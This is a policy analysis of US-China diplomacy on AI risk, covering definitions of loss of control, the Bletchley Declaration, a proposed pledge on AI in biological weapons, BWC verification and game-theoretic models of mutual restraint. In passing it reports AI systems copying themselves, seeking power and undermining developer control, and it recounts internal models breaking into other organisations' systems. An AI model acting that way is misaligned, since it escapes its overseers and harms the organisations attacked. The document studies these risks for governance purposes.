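In the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a nonbinding guidance document published in September 2025, Chinese officials acknowledged that advanced AI could escape human control. A passage quoted in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) warns that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, creating a risk that it would compete with humanity for control. The framework also calls for developers to test regularly whether a model could get out of control, but the quoted passages don't specify a test result that would require developers to stop.

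In the July speech, published in both languages as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), Xi said that because AI is advancing so fast, countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in the DigiChina forum that this was Xi's first known use of "loss of control" about AI specifically. In January he had used it about future technologies in general.

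The sentence from Shenzhen, that AI must always remain "under human control", is a stock phrase that states a goal. The same Chinese phrase appears in the 2025 framework and the July speech, and The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi used it at the White House in September. A leader who keeps insisting that something must never happen presumably thinks it could, but can also maintain that the situation is under control. In Shenzhen, Xinhua reported, Xi tied the phrase to a call for the two countries to "strengthen communication and coordination", which comes close to the second claim.

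Arcesati is not convinced that China's leaders worry about misalignment as Western safety researchers understand it, but some Chinese experts do worry about loss of control. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor and a leader of CnAISDA, called it the most concerning kind of AI risk in an interview with the newsletter Pekingnology. Before the May summit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, argued that loss of control could set off nuclear, biological and financial security problems, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

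### What Washington has said

Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump later revoked, went further in acknowledging this risk than any current American policy. Its definition of the most powerful models listed "evasion of human control or oversight" among the dangerous things such a model might enable. Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, says that experts poorly understand how frontier systems work inside and often cannot predict what one will do, and it calls for research into controlling them. An American official who wants to study the problem can therefore still cite a Trump document, though not one that describes AI escaping human control.

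Trump has talked about guardrails without saying what they should guard against. When asked after the May summit which kind he and Xi had discussed, he answered "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, 2026). In September he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). On the morning of the Washington summit, he said that both he and China wanted to leave the technology exactly where it was, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). Xi asked for safeguards at the White House the same day.

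Prosecutors can punish a company that was careless or a person who misused a model. That may well make companies more careful, but it does not stop a system that has already escaped their control.

Trump's tone was softer in November. According to BigGo Finance's account of his NBC interview after the Shenzhen meeting, he said it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" and that the two leaders had not gone into the definition. The account does not make clear whether he meant the definition of "minimum" or of superintelligence. On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it. The two statements are compatible, because undefined minimum guardrails could require nothing beyond existing law.

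Bessent has been more specific, but about a different danger. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) notes that in May he presented the planned AI protocol as a way to keep models from terrorists and criminals. The danger there is that a model follows its user's instructions and the user is malicious. Bessent also reported that humans should always take part in military decisions. This is closer to the question of losing control, but it limits what armed forces may delegate and does not address whether a system might stop obeying.

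The US government has already gone further than these statements by restricting the release of some models. The Center for American Progress describes a secret system of near-licensing for frontier models, under which the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The government has not told China or the American public which capabilities lead to restrictions.

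Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (SI), creates another difficulty. The White House said in September that both leaders had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), although Chinese reports still say "AI". Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any person, so a promise about losing control of SI might seem to cover only future systems.

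### Whose control?

The usual Chinese word in policy texts is *kekong* (可控), "controllable". Arcesati notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The Fudan University analysis uses the idea in the last sense when it predicts that China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supply chains that it perceives as "unstable, uncontrollable or insecure". The concern there is that Washington could tamper with Nvidia chips or cut off the supply, not that AI could escape human control.

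*Shikong* (失控), "loss of control", is used just as loosely. Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the Tsinghua CISS entry, finds no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and describes two senses: a system stops working according to its rules or human wishes, or people lose the ability to steer and manage it. The 2025 framework adds a third. One of its headings concerns the *shikong* of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, which terrorists might obtain from a chatbot. In this sense, the authorities lose control of the knowledge even though the chatbot does what its user asks.

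Xi's formula refers to *human* control, which sounds more like command of a machine, but it leaves open which humans would have that control. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, describes a Chinese programme for global AI rules that puts sovereignty and state control first and offers little on rights. On that view, a ministry that decides what a chatbot may say about Taiwan would count as keeping AI under human control. According to BigGo Finance, Trump objected in Shenzhen to regulation that would "control and suppress" the technology, so in English too "control" can mean officials' power over companies.

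The two governments could easily sign a joint statement about human control because each could interpret it differently. Beijing could read it as endorsing state supervision, and Washington could read it as meaning that engineers can shut a system off, so neither would have to change a rule. The difference would cause trouble at the first incident. If a criminal in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to shut down a port, Washington would say nobody had lost control because a person was in command throughout, while Beijing would say control had been lost because no state had any hold on the model. Officials on the incident channel would start by arguing about whether the case belonged there.

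Li also borrows two tests that courts use in international law to decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. A state has "overall control" if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions as well as paying or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the particular act. Li suggests applying these tests to AI systems in place of armed groups. If lawyers took up the idea, a government that had promised to keep its AI under control at all times might find it harder to deny responsibility for damage the AI caused. But if governments acknowledged that AI could escape control, one that had ordered an attack could claim that its software had escaped. A carefully written acknowledgment would state that a loss of control does not release anyone from the duty to warn and help.

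One way to avoid the ambiguity is to define the term. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which the American experts in the Track 2 dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua wrote and have since extended, defines it as humans being "unable to direct or oversee an AI system". Li's definition has two parts. The first is that a system fails to follow the objectives people intended, which would include minor errors such as a chatbot getting a recipe wrong. The second, that people cannot effectively oversee the system or intervene in its operation, is close enough to the American wording for diplomats to work with.

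The acknowledgment could also refer to stopping machines and leave out the word "control". The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the Brookings glossary quotes, require the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, includes the remark in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), whose quotations it chose to show Chinese goodwill. The remark is useful here because engineers can test whether a system can be switched off, and the result does not depend on anyone's view of the state.

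### What both governments signed in 2023

The United States and China have already agreed to most of the wording such an acknowledgment would need. On 1 November 2023, at a summit in Bletchley Park in England, they joined 26 other countries and the European Union in agreeing the Bletchley Declaration. The parties recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the causes. They also agreed that many AI risks are international by nature and "best addressed through international cooperation". These statements cover the first two claims of the proposed acknowledgment, but the declaration set no threshold for action.

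A bilateral text would therefore add little to what the two states have already said, except Trump's endorsement. His administration has distanced itself from Bletchley. At the successor summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and the United States declined to sign the final statement, which China signed.

Chinese and Western scientists have jointly warned that advanced AI could escape human control. They meet through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants include the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. At the first meeting, in England in October 2023, they called for coordinated action to prevent uncontrolled development. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power improperly,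 help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its abilities. In Venice that September they asked governments to prepare jointly for emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025 they wrote that some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' control.

These statements are not binding, but some of the people behind them have gained influence in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces the concern among elite Chinese scientists to about 2020. A year later, Gao Wen, who directs a major laboratory, co-wrote a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence. Yao, Xue Lan and fellow signatory Zeng Yi now help lead CnAISDA. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the association's creation "a significant victory" for those who had long warned of catastrophe, but leaves open how much influence it has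 within China.

### What happened in July 2026

At Bletchley, the governments were mostly discussing a hypothetical risk. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had broken into other organizations' systems. OpenAI's model had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to the Center for American Progress, both companies paused training on their new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, called the Hugging Face attack "by far the most visceral evidence" of what losing control could look like. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the attack.

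Whether these incidents were losses of control depends on the definition. The developers failed to contain their models but could still stop them, which falls well short of an escape. The incidents meet the first half of Li's definition, assuming nobody intended the break-ins, but they meet the American one only if staff could not direct or watch the models at the time. Under either definition, they support the modest claim that containment can fail at companies trying to maintain it. They provide little evidence about whether a model could hold out against people determined to shut it down.

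The other, slower development is that AI systems now help to build their successors. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter warning that progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories know the work first-hand, but their warning is a forecast rather than a measurement.

### Do agreed words lead to agreed action?

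The Bletchley Declaration is good evidence for the view that joint acknowledgments of risk don't lead to cooperation. The US and China agreed on the danger, but three years later they had produced no joint work on it. Other joint acknowledgments did lead to cooperation.

In March 1985 countries including the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. They promised to cooperate on research but did not agree to limit any chemicals. Two months later British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut the chemicals responsible. Because of the convention, negotiators already had a forum when the discovery was published.

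The closest parallel is the joint statement on climate change that the United States and China issued in April 2013, which described the scientific consensus as a compelling call to action. It set no targets but created a working group, which was due to report to senior officials that July and had by then chosen five practical projects in areas such as heavy trucks and electricity grids. In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi announced national emissions targets side by side, which helped to make the Paris Agreement possible a year later. The joint statement was not the only cause, since thick smog over Beijing in January 2013 had already made coal a domestic problem for China's leaders.

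The statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" has a mixed record. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on it in November 1985, and two years later they signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles, though talks on those missiles had begun in 1981. The five recognised nuclear powers repeated the statement in January 2022. Within two months, Russia invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on special alert.

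These are a few well-known cases, and people tend to forget the declarations that led nowhere. Still, the signatories in the ozone and climate cases had to meet again, and in the meantime evidence kept arriving in units that everyone accepted. AI has no such units, and a commentary from Tsinghua CISS contrasts climate change, which has measurable indicators, with AI, where nobody can prove which risk is the greatest. The commentary adds that American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents Silicon Valley's companies as indispensable partners in controlling it. A shared test of whether models can copy themselves or resist being switched off would give the two governments at least one measure they could both track.

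The other part requires only setting a meeting date. The Center for American Progress proposed a working group of officials, scientists and companies that would announce the date of its next meeting. The new AI dialogue could serve the same purpose if the two governments announced when it meets.

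## A joint statement on AI and state biological weapons programmes

Under this proposal, the United States and China would each declare that they will not use AI to develop biological weapons. Both have already outlawed these weapons, whereas they would struggle to agree on what losing control of an AI system means. The promise looks easy to make, but hardly anyone is campaigning for it, and neither government appears to have proposed it publicly.

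### Who has suggested it

James Lewis, the former negotiator who spoke at Brookings in October, has offered the clearest wording. He wrote about the idea for the Center for European Policy Analysis in the month when American researchers first used AI to design new viruses. Those viruses attack only bacteria, but the news led to calls for international rules. Lewis thinks the presidents of China, Russia and the United States could make a political commitment "not to engage in research that uses AI to develop advanced biological weapons". Or governments could agree on performance thresholds, as the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control arrangement, does for missile range and payload.

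Lewis expects neither, because the three presidents had other priorities and nobody understands AI well enough to write thresholds that would last. Lewis, who worded the pledge most clearly, concludes that calls for an agreement are premature and would rather amend existing non-proliferation agreements. The point about priorities is weaker now, since the three presidents' Shenzhen declaration shows that they can agree on a short security text when they want one.

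Two other texts come close to the pledge. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) outlines a hypothetical first stage in which the American and Chinese leaders promise to avoid using AI for "certain prohibited purposes", but does not list them. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) drew on a conference of more than 100 experts in California for *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. They want AI to strengthen the barriers against using biological weapons, but do not ask any government for a promise about its own laboratories.

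Most experts who discuss AI and biology focus on keeping terrorists and criminals from misusing models, rather than on state programmes. *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, written by Hass and Chan before the May summit, has the same focus. This aim is popular partly because pursuing it doesn't require accusing any government. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) adopted it in the *NTI CACDA Joint Statement 2026*, which came out of a Track 2 meeting in Beijing. Their statement also says that nobody should ever create "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. American and Chinese experts can therefore agree that something should never be made, at least when neither side suspects the other of having made it.

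### What the treaty already bans

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has 189 parties, including the United States and China. They promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons designed to deliver them. They also promise not to help anyone else do so. The treaty has no end date. A party may leave on three months' notice if it cites extraordinary events, but none has, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

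The ban covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", and the parties have repeatedly confirmed at their review conferences that it applies to new science. A weapon designed with the help of an AI model is therefore as illegal as one designed without it, and most of the proposed statement would restate an existing duty.

The statement could add to the treaty by covering research, as Lewis's wording explicitly does. The treaty bans developing and producing weapons but does not mention research or define where research ends and development begins.

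The treaty's exception for defensive work is a bigger gap. It allows work for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so a country may keep dangerous microbes to make a vaccine. A country may also want to study the weapons an enemy could build, which can look very much like making them. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without any live agent, to understand the threat. The American government considered the project defensive, but some of its officials doubted that the treaty allowed it.

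AI makes this kind of study cheaper and harder to classify. A defence laboratory could explore possible threats on a computer without handling any microbes, and a rule about types and quantities of agents gives little guidance on computer files. A joint statement covering such work would create a new commitment, but only a political one, because the United States and China are just two of the treaty's 189 parties and cannot change what it requires of the others.

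The treaty also has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto an investigation.

### Twenty-five years without inspections

Between 1995 and 2001 the parties negotiated a protocol to fill that gap. It would have required governments to declare their most relevant sites, accept visits from an international body and submit to investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the text in July 2001, and the negotiations never resumed. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American defence programmes and drug companies.

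The American objection had some merit. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that some specialists now think true verification may be impossible, because the same equipment and processes can produce both medicines and weapons. According to Lewis, governments once even considered restricting breweries. Lewis also recalls that the United States bombed a medicine factory in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show it was a weapons plant.

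But doing without inspections has also caused problems. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. South Africa and Iraq cheated too, as R Street points out in its case against signing AI agreements that nobody can check.

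In December 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification on its agenda. The group decides by consensus, so any one country can block a result. It was still meeting on 7 December 2026, when the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told it in a video message that the treaty had no permanent body to assess new science, no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He also warned that AI and other advances were making it easier to get the means to develop biological weapons.

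AI is only part of what the group has to address. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and materiel. A US–China statement about AI would not address most of that agenda.

### The AI verification system that Trump announced

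In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised specialists because American officials had been lukewarm about verification for decades. Russia called the idea "brilliant", Fluegel reports.

Trump did not explain how the system would work. By 4 December 2025 Fluegel had seen no further action and warned that the administration might drop the idea if nobody proposed a way to proceed. Guterres's message a year later shows that no such system had become part of the treaty.

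AI could do some of the work. Fluegel mentions scanning public information for hints of a covert programme, and software could read far more scientific papers and trade records than any team of analysts. As with missile warnings, though, most alarms would be false. Suppose that the world has 10,000 laboratories and factories that could support a weapons programme, and that five of them do. Suppose also that the system flags 95% of the guilty sites and 2% of the innocent ones. It would flag about 205 sites:

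- guilty: 5 × 0.95 ≈ 5
- innocent: 9,995 × 0.02 ≈ 200

Only about one in 43 flags in this invented example would be correct, but the list would still be useful because 205 sites are much easier to examine than 10,000. Someone would have to visit those sites, though, and the treaty provides no inspectors. Trump's system would work best with the kind of inspections that the United States rejected in 2001.

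Earning everyone's trust is the other hard part. A Chinese official would have little reason to believe an American model that flagged a Chinese army hospital as suspicious, especially if its developers kept the training data secret. Berke and colleagues want AI used for verification to meet existing standards for explaining its results and showing where the data came from, with people accountable for the judgement. They also want governments to protect these models from theft, because a cheating state could use a detection tool to learn how to hide its programme.

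Fluegel thinks specialists should treat the speech as a political opening and worry less about its technical content. The United States could, for example, offer poorer countries American AI tools for biomedical science and for the voluntary reports that parties file on how they carry out the treaty. That would suit a president who likes to export American technology, and it might well help the treaty, but it would not give the United States any information about laboratories in China.

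### What each government accuses the other of

The U.S. State Department reports regularly on whether other countries keep their arms control promises. The latest edition appears to be *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), published that April. In it, the department accuses Russia and North Korea of violating the BWC, but makes a less definite case against China. According to The Washington Times (2025), the report describes an offensive Chinese programme that ran from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s, and says nobody ever verified that China dismantled it. China denies that it ever had such a programme.

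The report also raises present-day concerns, noting that in November 2024 Bonnie Jenkins, then the senior American arms control official, drew attention to Chinese work on pharmaceutical-based agents and toxins. Such work can have medical purposes, so outsiders who know only that it exists cannot tell whether the treaty permits it.

American officials have tried to raise these concerns with China. In 2020 their Chinese counterparts failed to appear for a video meeting and blamed unspecified technical problems, The Washington Times (2021) reported. It was the first time in four years that Beijing had refused such a meeting. China postponed another in 2021 and cancelled one in early 2022, according to the Heritage Foundation's *China's Secretive Work in Biotechnology*. These are American accounts, and a cancelled meeting does not prove that a weapon exists. But if the two governments cannot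 hold a video call about the existing treaty, a new sentence about AI will not get them to meet regularly.

China also makes accusations against the United States. In March 2022 Foreign Ministry spokesperson Zhao Lijian claimed that the Pentagon controlled 26 laboratories in Ukraine and 336 in 30 countries, and demanded that Washington open them. The United States says it helps partner countries run their own public health laboratories safely. Chinese officials have also called for an investigation of Fort Detrick, the army base in Maryland that housed the American offensive programme until President Richard Nixon ended it in 1969.

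In November 2022 Russia asked the Security Council to investigate its claims about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. China was the only other member to vote in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Beijing also blames Washington for blocking verification since 2001, and the record supports that claim.

COVID-19 has made this worse. In the speech where he proposed the verification system, Trump blamed the pandemic on reckless experiments overseas, while Chinese officials have suggested that the virus may have come from the United States. Any joint text on biology would need approval from officials in both countries who believe, or have to say they believe, that the other country's laboratories endanger the world.

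### Why the nuclear statement is a poor model

The 2024 US–China promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is a tempting precedent for a statement on AI and biological weapons. It is one sentence long, needs no inspectors and reveals no secrets. Diplomats could quickly adapt its wording to cover biological weapons.

The main difficulty is that both states admit to having nuclear weapons, but neither admits to having biological ones. In Lima, Biden and Xi described how they would decide whether to use weapons they were known to have. A promise to keep AI out of a biological weapons programme could imply that such a programme exists. Drafters could avoid this by starting with the treaty's ban and applying it to AI. However, the other side would learn less from that than from a statement about who controls existing nuclear forces, because a government hiding a biological weapons programme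 could make the same promise as a government without one.

The two promises also protect different things. A few people make the decision to use a nuclear weapon at a single moment, so a rule can reserve that decision for them. A biological weapons programme involves years of work in many laboratories, and having a human in charge of it would not be reassuring. This may be why Berke and colleagues could write a specific rule for nuclear weapons, that AI must never start or authorise their use, but only a general one for biology.

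Self-interest also gives this statement weaker support than it gives the nuclear commitment. Leaders want to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves, whatever they have promised. They have good reasons not to use biological weapons, which Lewis calls unpredictable and as likely to infect the attacker as the enemy, and AI does not change those reasons. But the Soviet case shows that a government may build biological weapons even when using them would be foolish, particularly if it suspects that its rival is building them.

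Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden, goes further and doubts that the nuclear statement can serve as a model for any other weapon. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one" because he sees no other military capability for which the two governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. This is convincing for drones and cyberattacks but less so for biological weapons, which both governments have already renounced entirely. His other objection, that nobody could verify an agreement and China would probably not keep it, applies fully to biological weapons.

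### A weak, a middle and a strong text

A weak text would reaffirm the BWC and state that its ban covers weapons designed with the help of AI. A middle version would also bar both governments from using AI to work out how to make a biological agent more harmful, even to prepare defences against it, unless a named senior official had approved the project under published rules. A strong version would also require each side to list the defence laboratories that use AI in work on dangerous microbes and let the other side's experts visit some of them.

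| Question | Weak | Middle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does each side promise? | To apply an existing ban to AI | To restrict and approve some defence research | To declare laboratories and accept visits as well |
| Who would do it? | Two foreign ministries | Defence and health agencies, which must write and follow the rules | The same agencies, and teams of visiting experts |
| What does each side give up or reveal? | Nothing | Where it draws the line between defence and offence | Sites, staff, methods and perhaps gaps in its defences |
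| How would anyone notice a breach? | A defector or a leak | The same, though anyone could see that a government had failed to publish rules | Visitors might notice contradictions, but would not see a site left off the list |
| What would change in practice? | Almost nothing | Risky defence projects would need one more signature | Each side would know more about the other's declared work |

The two presidents could release the weak version in Miami. It would do little harm, and it might help an official who wanted to put biology on the agenda of the AI dialogue. R Street's worry that an agreement constrains an honest party while a cheat gains hardly applies, because the treaty already binds both countries. But in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (2026), Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told senators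 that he would seek "verifiable and enforceable" agreements, and even this text would fail that standard. Members of Congress might also complain that by signing, the president had cleared China of the concerns in his own State Department's report.

The strong version has a discouraging precedent. In 1992, after President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the Soviet Union broke the treaty, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to exchange visits. American and British experts visited Russian civilian sites, and Russian experts visited sites that included Pfizer plants in the United States. The visits stopped within a few years because the governments could not agree on access to military laboratories, which mattered most. They stopped even though Russia had admitted the violation and wanted Western goodwill. China has made no such admission, and Hass and Chan do not expect either side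 to accept binding limits on its military capabilities at this stage.

The middle version is the most worthwhile because it deals with the defensive research that the treaty leaves vague. Its weakness, which the 2015 promise on commercial hacking shares, is that a rule about a project's aim depends on what its managers say they intend. American laboratories might also follow the rule while Chinese ones ignored it. That would do only modest harm to the side that complied, since the rule would delay a justified project without forbidding it.

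A joint statement would not need a new institution. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) already have a form for annual reports on their biological defence programmes, though many do not file one. The United States and China could each add a paragraph saying whether those programmes use AI to study dangerous agents and which office approves the work. This would not reveal whether either country had a secret programme, but it would require each government to decide on a rule for its own scientists, which either could do without the other's agreement.

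## Matching steps taken without a signed agreement

In a reciprocal unilateral measure, a government adopts a safety rule for its own laboratories and says publicly that it expects the other government to do the same. This requires no joint text or Senate vote, and the two countries need not first agree on what "human control" means. However, the other government may never respond. Parallel declarations reduce this risk because officials settle the content privately and both governments then publish at about the same time, as they did in September 2026.

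### Osgood's scheme and the autumn of 1991

The American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out the method in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). Osgood thought an arms race could be reversed if one side started with a concession. It would announce the step in advance, invite a response without demanding one, and act on the promised date even if the other side had said nothing. The concession had to be easy to observe and small enough to leave the country able to defend itself. If the other side responded, the next step could be larger. If it tried to exploit the concession, the first side would resist firmly on that point but keep the wider offer open.

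The best-known case came almost thirty years later, on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty. By contrast, START, the treaty on long-range weapons they had signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate.

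The circumstances were favourable, though. The Soviet Union was collapsing after a failed coup, and both governments had reason to gather up warheads before any went missing. The informal arrangement also included no inspections, so when American officials later accused Russia of not finishing what it had promised, no outsider could determine whether they were right.

Biological weapons show how this approach can fail. The United States gave them up on its own in 1969, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. Satellites and host countries can detect at least some of an army's removal of nuclear shells from its bases, but very little of the work inside a laboratory, where most AI work also happens.

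### How much the future has to matter

On 8 September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, Bessent said of AI development, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If Chinese officials reason the same way, both countries will race even if each would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they have worked out when repeated dealings make cooperation possible.

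Suppose that in each round, each side either holds back or races. The invented figures below show what one side gets.

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other side holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back.

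Suppose that the rounds continue indefinitely and each side holds back until it catches the other racing, then races forever. Let *d* be the value of a point in the next round compared with a point now. If *d* is 0.9, ten points next round are worth nine now.

1. A side that always holds back gets 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, which adds up to 3 / (1 − d).
2. A side that races gets 5 at once. If the other side notices after that round, both race from then on, so the total is 5 + d + d² + …, or 5 + d / (1 − d).
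3. Restraint holds if the first total is at least as large as the second: 3 / (1 − d) ≥ 5 + d / (1 − d).
4. Multiplying by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d ≥ 0.5.

A side that cheats gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round. If each round is worth half as much as the one before it, the later losses add up to 2 points, which equals the gain.

If the other side takes *n* rounds to notice, the cheating side gets 5 points in each of those rounds and 1 point in each later round, for a total of 5(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d) + dⁿ / (1 − d). Continued cooperation yields 3 / (1 − d), which is at least as much if 3 ≥ 5 − 4dⁿ, or dⁿ ≥ 0.5.

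| Rounds before the other side notices | Lowest value of *d* at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |

Leaders must value the round in which punishment starts at least half as much as the present one, however long detection takes. If a round lasts six months and cheating goes unnoticed for four rounds, they must value the round two years from now at least half as much as the current one.

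A larger prize for racing raises the required value of *d*. If racing against a restrained rival is worth 9 points instead of 5, *d* must be at least 0.75 when cheating is detected after one round and 0.93 when it is detected after four. The prize could be large in AI because a developer with a lead can use its models to help build the next ones. *d* also cannot exceed the chance of a next round. If each round carries a 30% chance that one country gains a decisive lead or that relations collapse, *d* is at most 0.70, and restraint fails if cheating takes two or more rounds to detect.

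### Accidents, mistakes and elections

The model shows that restraint can last, but not how it starts. If each side expects the other to race, neither has a reason to stop, and mutual racing is as stable as mutual restraint. Osgood's small first step is meant for this situation because it lets a country test that expectation at little risk.

The model also assumes that nobody makes mistakes. If there is a 5% chance in each round that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated, and the punishment is permanent, restraint has only about a 36% chance of surviving 20 rounds. Punishing for one round and then trying again would let restraint survive more mistakes, but a side that cheated would also lose less by getting caught.

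Governments do not play indefinitely either, and Trump leaves office in January 2029. In a game with a known last round, each side has nothing to lose by racing at the end, so it expects the other to race then, and the same reasoning undermines cooperation in the round before. Real governments do not follow this logic strictly, since institutions and parties outlast presidents, but a leader near the end of a term is a weaker partner. AI developers are also companies, so a president who wants them to hold back needs legal authority to compel them, whereas Bush could order the army to remove its shells.

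Most importantly, the model leaves out the danger that racing poses to the side that races. If accidents from careless development made that side lose 3 points a round, it would score 2 points against a restrained rival and −2 against another racer. Holding back would score 3 and 0, so it would be better in both cases. Restraint would then not require either side to monitor the other or care about the future.

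*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) relies on roughly this second version of the game. Under what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", each country reduces the risks from its own models, whatever the other does, because it considers that essential to its own security. Any binding agreement is a bonus. Talks would help each side get better at making AI safe and learn what the other is doing. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if the technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

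Which of the two games applies depends on the measure. A company probably gains more than it loses by testing a model before using it internally, because its own systems are the first that a bad model could damage. A slowdown in training is much more like the first game, because the country that slows down gives up part of its lead and the benefit depends on what its rival does. Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

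### Two announcements, one set of promises

The texts that Washington and Beijing published in September 2026 are the closest they have come to matching each other on AI in writing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) appeared late on a Friday, Washington time. China's list followed about ten hours later in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, published the same sentences on AI as Xinhua, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes them beside the American ones.

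| Subject | American text | Chinese text in English |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
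| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Officials must have settled these sentences together, since the two texts match much less closely elsewhere. The American text says that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon, according to Yonhap, while the Chinese list says that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one. The Chinese list also omits the coal purchases that the White House announced.

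The American and Chinese wordings on AI differ slightly. "Established" suggests that the dialogue already exists, while "agree on the establishment" suggests that the two sides still have to create it, but this difference may come from translation. An October meeting would have met the American deadline but missed the Chinese date, which gave Washington slightly more leeway. Neither wording allows for a first meeting in December.

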